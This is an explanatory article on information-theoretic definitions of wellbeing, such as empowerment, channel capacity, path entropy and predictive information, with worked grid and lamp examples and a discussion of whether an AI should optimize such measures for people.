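# Information-theoretic definitions of wellbeing, and whether AI should optimize them

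## What the proposals claim and the information theory behind them

Information-theoretic definitions of wellbeing measure how well an agent is doing with quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, animal, robot or program. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The proposals come from artificial-life research, robotics, theoretical neuroscience and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some researchers use such a quantity to drive a robot's behaviour, some use it to explain animal behaviour, and some propose that an AI should try to increase it in the people around it.

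### The appeal of a formula

Much of the formula's appeal is that it can be applied without specifying a task. Someone who designs an adaptive machine normally has to write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for each task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would work for any species or robot. They observed that chimpanzees compete for status, people and states compete for money and power, and Othello players try to keep many moves open. They took the common element to be a position from which one could do many different things if one wanted to. Their measure of it depends only on what the agent can do and what it can sense, not on a task or the "meaning" of any action.

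In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) express the same thought by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it would change their lives. Most would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and in prison. On this account, these are all preferences for being prepared, and a formula for preparedness should apply in the same way to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank and the sugar around a bacterium.

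This approach is attractive for AI because nobody has a complete list of what people value, and an AI that works from a wrong list may do harm. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite arguments that people's goals change, that observers cannot reliably identify them, and that predictions of them remain uncertain. Their working hypothesis is that an AI could be both safe and useful without any beliefs about what a particular person actually wants, so long as it protects people's ability to reach whatever they might want. But they reject the formula of Klyubin and colleagues for this purpose because it has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals.

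### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random outcome, in bits. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is in between, since a guess of "heads" will usually but not always be right. For this coin, heads has a surprise of log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits, and tails has a surprise of log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. The entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how often each outcome happens, which is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is written h(0.1), the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

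Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a lamp has a faulty switch. Nine times in ten the lamp does what the switch position calls for, and one time in ten it does the opposite. A person tosses a fair coin to choose between "on" and "off". An onlooker who cannot see the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. An onlooker who can see it still has h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, because of the fault. The switch position therefore carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, a little over half of what it would carry if the switch always worked.

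That figure depends on how the person uses the switch, even if the wiring stays the same. If they choose "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82% of the time, the onlooker's initial uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. If they always choose "on", the mutual information is zero, because learning a choice that never varies does not reduce the onlooker's uncertainty.

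Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

The best input for the faulty switch is an even coin toss, so the switch's capacity is 0.53 bits however anyone actually uses it. The formula for it is 1 − h(p), where p is the probability of a fault. When each input leads to one certain output, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs: 1 bit for two outputs, 3 bits for eight. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative method, computes the capacity of noisier and more complicated channels.

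| How often the lamp obeys the switch | Channel capacity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half. A switch with its wires crossed has the full capacity of 1 bit, because a person who knows about the fault can press the other way. The capacity is still 1 bit if the person doesn't know and gets the wrong result every time. Capacity depends on how well the outputs distinguish the inputs, not on whether the output is the one somebody wanted.

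Capacity also differs from mutual information in how it treats cause and effect. Mutual information is symmetric, so a barometer's needle and tomorrow's weather carry the same number of bits about each other, even though pushing the needle does not bring rain. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity is a causal quantity because it presupposes complete control over the input. A researcher therefore cannot calculate the capacity from actions to consequences just from a record of past behaviour. Salge and colleagues explain that the researcher has to set the actions independently and observe what follows, or rule out common causes in some other way.

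### Three families of measure

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations or to the later state of the world. Predictive information is the mutual information between a process's past and its future. Free energy is an upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are under its own model of the world, so lower values are better. This is a different quantity from free energy in thermodynamics.

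Empowerment, free energy and predictive information are related, but they can be optimal in different states. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, computed all three on the Ising model, a simple physics model of a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. They treated each magnet as an agent, varied the strength of that tendency, and looked for the strength that optimized each measure. Empowerment was highest, and free energy lowest, when the tendency was stronger than the critical value at which the whole grid begins to line up. Predictive information was highest either near the critical value or below it, depending on the rule by which the magnets flip. No one thinks magnets have wellbeing, but the result shows that an instruction to maximize "the information-theoretic measure" is incomplete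 until someone chooses the measure, because the choice changes which state of the world counts as best.

### Theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with things that are good only as a means, such as wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes three standard theories: hedonism identifies wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theories with getting what one wants, and objective list theories with having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, which need not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. All three face well-known objections. Many people would refuse a machine that gave them delightful illusions for life, which counts against hedonism. Desire theories imply that counting blades of grass would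 be good for a brilliant mathematician who wanted to do that above all else, which is hard to accept. Some critics find objective lists elitist. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, argues against choosing only one of these theories, because virtue, achievement, satisfaction and happiness contribute to one another.

None of the standard theories defines wellbeing in terms of bits. The closest idea is probably autonomy, which some philosophers include on their objective list. They mean an informed and reflective life of one's own, and having many available outcomes is at most one part of that.

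### Four claims that need different evidence

Writers tend to conflate four claims about these measures: that wellbeing consists in the quantity, that the quantity correlates with wellbeing, that it is a means to whatever people want, and that it distinguishes agents from other things. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, richer people may on the whole fare better, and money is certainly a means to many ends, but hardly anyone thinks that a good life consists in having it.

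*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) states unusually explicitly that wellbeing consists in an information-theoretic quantity. It defines an agent's wellbeing at a given moment as the logarithm of the probability that the agent's own model of the world gives to its current data, and harm as the negative of that number. To support a definition like this, one would have to show that any two lives with the same score are equally good for the people who live them, however much they differ in other ways. The evidence for that is reflective judgement about cases, as it is for hedonism and its competitors, and one convincing counterexample seriously weakens the definition. The paper instead offers evidence that equations built on the definition reproduce known behaviour of biological collectives under harm. This seems to me reasonable support for a theory of how creatures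 respond to harm, but it leaves open whether a low score is what makes the harm bad for them.

That match with observed behaviour supports a model of how creatures respond to harm, but that model could be right even if the definition of wellbeing is wrong. The same paper counts an agent as aligned with a person when the agent conforms to that person's model of the world, and notes that a rock at rest can meet this condition without being helpful.

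A claim of correlation is more modest and easier to test. Testing it requires measuring the quantity and wellbeing separately, across many people and situations. Salge and colleagues derive a prediction of this kind. If people judge their situation by something like empowerment, the states they call preferable should tend to have more of it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. These findings support the prediction, though they come from a task in which the goal was control.

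Even a solid correlation would not be enough for an AI that maximizes the measure, because the AI seeks the highest-scoring state and a correlation describes only the average trend. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) simulated random environments and scored their states in three ways: by a person's empowerment, by how much the person's behaviour would reveal about their goal, and by how likely the person was to attain each of many possible goals. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

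The claim about means is the most intuitive. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, argues that whatever your values, you would probably like more health, wealth and power, at least as options. The claim needs evidence that raising the measure improves people's chances of reaching the goals they actually have, in the surroundings they actually live in. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward, so a higher score alone does not provide that evidence. Salge and colleagues also note an exception to the claim, which is that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is low in empowerment.

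Theorems from AI safety show that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, but these results don't automatically apply to empowerment, which is defined as a channel capacity. The theorems define power by how well an agent could do by its objectives if it acted optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares this definition with empowerment and gives examples in which two states have equal empowerment, however many steps ahead one looks, although one of them gives the agent more control over the path it will take.

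Finally, some researchers use these quantities to define what counts as an agent. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes empowerment as a metric for agency in AI systems, and distinguishes the control a system could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and what it can actually do. High scores for things we already regard as agents and low scores for everything else would support using empowerment this way. But the formula applies to anything with an input and an output, which made it attractive, so even the faulty lamp switch gets a score. A defender therefore has to add a threshold or another condition and justify it.

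Success would still not show that the agent is a welfare subject, something for which things can go well or badly. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that all the major theories of welfare tie it partly to a being's mental life. They accept that growing is in a sense good for a plant but deny that this gives the plant wellbeing.

### Six checks, in order

Anyone judging one of these proposals can apply six checks in order, since each check depends on the ones before it.

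1. Compute it. Fix the actions, the observations and the horizon (the number of steps ahead over which one measures influence or prediction), and work out the number for a small case. Two proposals that sound alike can part company here.
2. Compare it with what people value. Look for lives that score high and go badly, and for lives that score low and go well.
3. See what else it counts. A formula that applies to any agent may also give a high score to a thermostat or a company.
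4. Build it. Train an assistant to raise the measure for a person and watch what the assistant does, including to a bystander, a person affected by an assistant that is serving someone else.
5. Push it to its maximum. A measure that follows wellbeing through the ordinary range can leave it behind at the extreme, and a capable optimizer will go to the extreme.
6. Repair it. Change the measure, or limit how hard the AI pursues it, and then run the earlier checks again on the new version.

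## Measuring control: empowerment and channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent as a sender whose messages travel through the world and come back to its own sensors. Their 2005 definition lets the agent act for n steps and then reads the sensor once:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions that begins at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(aⁿ) is any probability distribution over these sequences. If an agent has a hundred actions but they all produce the same reading, its empowerment is zero.

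Their case for empowerment as a universal utility function is biological. All organisms use homeostasis to keep quantities such as body temperature and sugar levels within limits, but evolution had to select those quantities separately for different groups of organisms. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that needed no such list and was local, meaning that an agent could work it out from its nearby options without a long history or a map of the whole world. They hypothesize that a signal like this helps individuals survive and so speeds up evolution. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) adds that a population can try only a small fraction of all possible behaviours, so a general guide would be useful wherever evolution has not yet built a specific drive. The definition needs no special rule for death, because a dead animal cannot affect what it senses and so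 has zero empowerment. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore avoid predators.

Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. They concede that no work on empowerment up to 2013 had settled the hypothesis. Even if it is true, it concerns what helps an organism survive and reproduce. Linking that to the organism's wellbeing would take a further argument.

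### A grid worked by hand

At each step, an agent on a large square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences. Many end in the same cell. For example, north then south, east then west, and staying twice all bring the agent back to its starting cell. This diagram shows how many of the 25 sequences end in each cell, with the starting cell in the middle.

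```
          1
      2   2   2
  1   2   5   2   1
      2   2   2
          1
```

The sequences reach 13 different cells. Nothing in this world is random, so the agent's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The agent would reach this maximum by picking one sequence for each cell and choosing among those 13 with equal probability.

In a corner, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Eleven of the 25 sequences now end in the starting cell, shown here at the bottom left, and the agent can reach only 6 cells.

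```
   1
   5   2
  11   5   1
```

Its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. In a cell with walls on all four sides, every sequence ends where it began, so the empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

On open ground, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. Klyubin and colleagues also computed empowerment for a maze of 10 by 10 cells. With a horizon of five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). Cells with high empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, even though the calculation covered only five or ten steps. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general when a local score will reflect a global property like this one, since the world may be quite different just beyond the horizon.

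### Why randomness does not raise the score

Suppose that, with some probability, a gust of wind cancels the agent's action and drops it on one of the same 13 cells, each equally likely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) applies the formula for mutual information to an agent's action A and the state S′ that follows, which gives H(S′) − H(S′|A). Noise can make the first term large by making the end state harder to predict, but it also makes the second term large, because even someone who knows the actions cannot tell where the agent will land. If a gust always comes, both terms are 3.70 bits and the difference is zero. If a gust comes one time in ten, the agent lands on the cell it was heading for with probability 0.9 + 0.1/13, or 0.908, and on each of the others with probability 0.008. H(S′|A) is then 0.775 bits, so the empowerment is 2.93 bits.

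| Chance of a gust | Cells where the agent may end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 10% | 13 | 2.93 bits |
| 50% | 13 | 1.05 bits |
| 100% | 13 | 0 bits |

The same holds for the locked cell. If guards move a prisoner at random to any of 13 cells, the prisoner's future becomes much less certain, but the prisoner's empowerment is still zero. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory. Scrambling an outcome after an action cannot make the outcome carry more information about the action.

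An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid anything it cannot predict, including other agents. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) develops the case where the amount of noise depends on where the agent is.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, step by step

When actions have noisy outcomes, counting reachable cells no longer measures empowerment, and the action probabilities that maximize information are rarely obvious. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds them by repeated adjustment. Suppose an agent at a doorway can choose "stay", which always leaves it on this side, or "go", which takes it through half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was.

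1. Start with any probabilities that give every action some chance, here 50% each. An action that starts at zero can never leave zero.
2. Work out how often each outcome then occurs. The agent ends up through the door 25% of the time and on this side 75% of the time.
3. Give each action a score d for how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)]. For "stay" this is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. For "go" it is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208.
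4. Average the scores, weighting each by its action's probability. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the current probabilities.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives 0.667 for "stay" and 0.577 for "go", which rescale to 53.6% and 46.4%.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the mutual information barely changes.

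| Round | Probability of "go" | Score of "stay" | Score of "go" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The algorithm shifts weight towards "stay", because its outcome is certain, until both actions have the same score. The true capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the highest individual score, so after two rounds it must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. The exact value is log₂ 1.25, or 0.322 bits. A door that works half the time therefore gives the agent about a third of the 1 bit it would have if the door always worked.

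The 40% figure is part of the best distribution, which Salge and colleagues stress is a device for measuring how much the agent could do. They note that an agent seeking high empowerment would not normally follow this distribution. It would use the calculation to compare places, then move to the one with the highest value.

### Choices the evaluator has to make

The formula leaves several choices open, and anyone measuring a person's empowerment has to make all of them. Most of these choices can reverse which of two situations has the higher empowerment.

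Empowerment depends most obviously on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In two steps, an agent in the middle of a closed room of 3 by 3 cells can reach all 9 cells, for 3.17 bits, while an agent in a long corridor one cell wide can reach only 5, for 2.32 bits. Over ten steps the corridor scores higher, because the agent can reach 21 cells there, for 4.39 bits, and still only 9 in the room. A longer horizon can also remove the differences between positions. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with a hundred steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all situations look the same to an agent that can do and perceive everything.

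Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the open grid and gave the agent five steps. When the agent could push the box and sense where the box was, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, where the agent could produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent's actions had the same effects on the world. A sensor that records too much can also inflate empowerment. If an agent in a locked cell can sense a record of its own past actions, all 25 two-step sequences lead to different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. That is higher than the two-step empowerment of an agent on open ground that senses only its position.

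Some researchers therefore measure influence on the state of the world, whether or not the agent perceives it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does so because its agents read text, and the same situation can be worded in many ways. A calculation that treated each wording as a new outcome would count a change of phrasing as a change in the world. But the evaluator still has to decide which parts of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit with a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. The choice is fairly easy for a robot arm, but for a person it requires judging which differences in the world matter to them, which is the kind of judgement the measure was meant to avoid. An evaluator who includes everything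 will also count influence over details irrelevant to any goal the person might have.

Another choice is whether the agent may react to what happens along the way. In the 2005 definition, the agent fixes all n actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, later actions can depend on earlier observations. Suppose a lamp's switch is wired in reverse on half of all days, at random, and an indicator shows after the first step whether it is reversed that day. If the agent decides in advance how to press the switch, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever it decides, so its open-loop empowerment over the lamp is zero. An agent that checks the indicator before pressing the switch can turn the lamp on or off as it chooses.

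Because mutual information is symmetric, it cannot measure closed-loop control properly. Someone who dances to a radio moves in ways that carry many bits about the music, but has no effect on what the radio plays. Directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it for n actions A and n observations O as

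I(A→O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations revealed. For the lamp, the term for the indicator is zero, because no action affects it. The term for the lamp is 1 bit, because once the indicator is known, the press decides the outcome. For the dancer, every term is zero. Abel and colleagues also recall a conservation law, under which the total mutual information between actions and observations equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. They call the maximum directed information from observations to actions the agent's plasticity, and they prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

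Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all the ways an agent could act and react. It usually covers every observation along the way, not only the last one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt a version that scores the whole route through the world's states, and show that it is never lower than the open-loop or end-point versions. On the grid, the agent on open ground has 25 distinguishable routes, or 4.64 bits, and the agent in the corner has 11, or 3.46 bits. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be true of mazes, where the agent knows in advance what each action will do, but people constantly look before they act, so an open-loop score seems hard to justify for them.

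Effective empowerment skips the maximization and uses the actions that the agent actually takes. An agent on open ground that picks each step at random has a two-step effective empowerment of 3.54 bits, a little below the maximum of 3.70, because many of its sequences cancel out. In the corner it has 2.11 bits. An agent that always stays put has an effective empowerment of zero in both places, although it could leave at any moment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example of random choice, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, so the state looks almost like one with no options. The maximum is 1 bit, which reflects the two real alternatives.

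Song and colleagues define effective empowerment for a language-model agent by drawing a future state at a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. They measure how much information the agent's current action gives about that state and average the result over the states the agent visits. This is much easier to estimate than a maximum over everything the agent might have done, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) both train assistants on it. But effective empowerment depends on how the agent actually behaves, so a contented person with settled habits scores low however many options they have. They would score higher if they became less predictable in ways that affected the future. Only the maximum measures options that people may never use, which matters if the proposal is meant to protect those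 options.

Finally, calculating empowerment requires the probabilities that link actions to outcomes. An agent calculating its own empowerment takes these from its model of the world, which may be wrong. A prisoner who does not know that the door is unlocked will calculate zero bits when the correct figure is several. Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty in the model has the same effect as noise in the world, so a badly understood situation gets a low score even if the agent could control it. One cannot tell from the score alone whether the model is uncertain or the world is noisy. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes another possible distortion, in which errors in a learned model lead an agent to favour states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

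Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its current situation. The agent with the unreliable lamp has 1 bit of empowerment every day if it knows at the outset which kind of day it is, but none if it never finds out, because each press is then equally likely to turn the lamp on or off. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that empowerment with no information about the situation is never higher than the average with partial information, which is never higher than the average with full information. An AI that scores a person's options using its own, better information may therefore credit the person with control that they don't know they have.

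### Approximations for larger problems

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the action sequences get longer. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two steps, nearly 10 million of ten steps, and about 95 trillion of twenty. One remedy, impoverished empowerment, keeps only the sequences that add most to the score and builds longer ones from them. It can miss a valuable option that begins with an unpromising step.

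In the physical world, an agent that could set its position and read it back without error would have infinite empowerment, because a position is a real number with unlimited digits. Keeping empowerment finite requires some noise or limit on precision, which the evaluator often has to choose. The simplest method is to divide positions into bins, but the boundaries make empowerment differ between points where the line itself is the same. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move 0.2 units either way along a line and whose position the evaluator rounds to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can end up in bin 1 or bin 2, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, while at 1.0 it can only stay in bin 1, which gives it zero.

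Other methods sample many possible outcomes from a model and run Blahut–Arimoto on the samples. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judges this too slow for a robot that has to decide as it moves, because each round of the algorithm needs fresh estimates of expensive integrals. A much faster method treats the effect of actions as approximately linear, with bell-shaped noise. It then splits the world into separate channels, each with a gain g that reflects how strongly the agent's effort shows up in the outcome, and adds up their capacities:

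C = Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ).

Pᵢ is the share of a fixed power budget P that goes to channel i. The budget is a new free parameter, and it can change which state has the highest empowerment. Suppose one state offers a single channel with a gain of 4, and another offers two channels with a gain of 2 each. With a budget of 1, the single channel gives more empowerment (1.16 bits against 1.00). With a budget of 4, the pair gives more (2.32 bits against 2.04). Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum whose motor moved it towards states of higher empowerment. With a weak motor, the pendulum typically swung up and balanced upright. With a stronger one, the hanging position became attractive, and in some runs the pendulum stayed there. The linear method also tends to blur sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when it comes within reach of a box.

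For high-dimensional problems, researchers train neural networks to estimate the information. Belikov explains one approach, in which a network predicts an action from the states before and after it. If the network predicts much better than it could from the agent's habits alone, the action must have clearly affected the later state. On average, this method gives an estimate at or below the agent's effective empowerment, which is itself at or below the maximum. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little influence, that it makes little use of the influence it has, or that the network predicts poorly.

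Song and colleagues instead train networks to distinguish the future that followed from futures taken from other episodes. They do this once with the agent's action as an input and once without it, and their estimate is the difference between the two training scores. Each score is a lower bound, but their difference can be too high or too low, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain. In small test worlds where they could also compute the answer directly, the estimates ranked states much as the direct calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored highest. When the researchers varied the wording of the descriptions, the direct method became much less accurate, while the learned estimate remained accurate. These tests used a grid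 of 25 cells and a puzzle with 81 configurations, so they do not establish how accurate the method is in settings where the answer cannot be computed directly.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a simpler bound. The information an action carries about the future cannot exceed the entropy of the action itself, so the paper uses a language model to estimate how unpredictable a person's next piece of text is. This takes little compute, but it doesn't measure consequences, so random typing scores very high whether or not it changes anything.

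### Counting states and the entropy of future paths

People often explain empowerment as "keeping your options open". Two simpler measures, the number of states an agent can reach and the entropy of its possible futures, fit that phrase about equally well. The table applies them to the two-step grid, using the entropy of the end cell as a simple stand-in for that of the whole path.

| Situation | Cells where the agent may end up | Empowerment | Effective empowerment of a random walker | Entropy of the random walker's end cell |
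|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3.54 bits | 3.54 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits | 2.11 bits | 2.11 bits |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Open ground, a gust every time | 13 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so the two measures rank situations in the same order. They differ when outcomes are unreliable, because a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand attempts adds as much to the count as one it can reach at will. Entropy is a worse measure because it ranks the ground with constant gusts, where the agent controls nothing, above calm open ground.

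Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made the entropy of future paths the basis of a physical model of intelligent behaviour. They consider all the paths a system might take from its present state up to a time horizon τ, compute the entropy S of that collection, and apply a force that pushes the system towards states from which S is larger:

F = T ∇S.

T sets the strength of the force, and ∇S is the direction in which the entropy rises fastest. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung up a hanging pole and balanced it. In another, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, releasing a third disc stuck inside. In a fourth, two discs pulled together on a string to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer interpret the last two as tool use and social cooperation. Pole balancing is also a standard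 demonstration of empowerment, and Salge and colleagues describe the entropic force as a simpler, less specific "proto-empowerment".

The two measures nevertheless respond to randomness in opposite ways. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the entropic force vanishes when the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one future. Empowerment is highest under those conditions, because nothing interferes with the agent's choices. They differ because empowerment treats the agent's actions as free inputs and subtracts any variety that does not come from them, while path entropy does not distinguish the agent's choices from other sources of variety. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) presents the principle as giving every available future path the same probability. On that reading, path entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths, and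 on a grid without noise it equals the closed-loop empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the entropic force cannot explain the reported behaviour. When time advances in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies that the noise adds at each step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, as it was in the simulations, that sum is the same from every starting state, so it rises in no direction and the force is zero. Walls that absorbed the particle could change this, but the simulated walls reflected it, and Kappen argues that reflection leaves the entropy unchanged. Kappen allows that hidden variables might account for the tool and cooperation results, though not for the particle in the box or the pole. The objection does not apply to empowerment, which differs between the corner and the open ground even without noise.

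## Measuring prediction and survival: predictive and semantic information

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do. Predictive information depends on the pattern in what actually happens to it, and semantic information depends on which facts about its surroundings it needs to survive. The researchers who developed these two quantities wanted to measure complexity, make robots explore, or define what an agent is. They did not intend to measure welfare, so anyone who uses the quantities to do so has to argue separately that a higher score is better for the agent.

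### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations:

I(past; future) = H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future).

The last term is the entropy of the two stretches taken together. If the past and future are independent, this term equals the sum of the other two and the result is zero. In a Markov process, where each observation depends only on the one before it, the formula reduces to H(next) − H(next | present). The table applies it to four sequences of zeros and ones.

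| Sequence | Uncertainty about the next symbol | Uncertainty once the present symbol is known | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Changes 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Changes every time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the third sequence, each symbol repeats with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1. Over a long run, half the symbols are zeros, so someone who has not been watching has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Someone who knows the present symbol has h(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty lamp switch, because the present symbol predicts the next one as well as the switch position predicts the lamp.

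A high score requires experience that is both varied and orderly. The constant sequence has no variety, and the coin tosses are varied but unpredictable. Most people dislike both monotony and chaos, so predictive information has some initial appeal as a measure of a good life. But a repeating cycle of k different symbols scores log₂ k bits, so a clock or a regular but empty life can also score highly.

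Bialek and colleagues propose predictive information as a measure of complexity. It can grow without limit when there is a rule to learn. Each toss of a coin with an unknown bias reveals a little more about the bias, and so about all later tosses. For a rule with K unknown numbers, N observations carry roughly (K/2) log₂ N bits about the future. The coin has one unknown number, so an observer must quadruple the number of tosses to gain each further bit. The total information in the tosses grows in proportion to N, so the predictive share shrinks towards zero.

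Bialek and colleagues come closest to saying what is good for an organism when they argue that nonpredictive information is useless to it. Acting takes time, so an observation can guide an action only if it is still informative about the world when the action happens. But predictive information is not necessarily useful, since a prisoner may be able to predict every meal for the next year and have no use for the knowledge.

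Predictive information is also a property of a set of possible histories, not of a single history. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever. Every possible history is constant, but the predictive information is 1 bit, because the first toss reveals the results of all the others. The constant sequence in the table scores zero only because no other sequence was possible. An evaluator can therefore give the same monotonous life different scores by comparing it with different alternatives.

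A high score also doesn't show that the agent is doing anything. A spectator's past observations can predict later ones without the spectator affecting any of them, just as a barometer can predict the weather without affecting it. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) adds that the persistence of a state is not by itself evidence that a system maintains itself.

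### Robots that maximize predictive information

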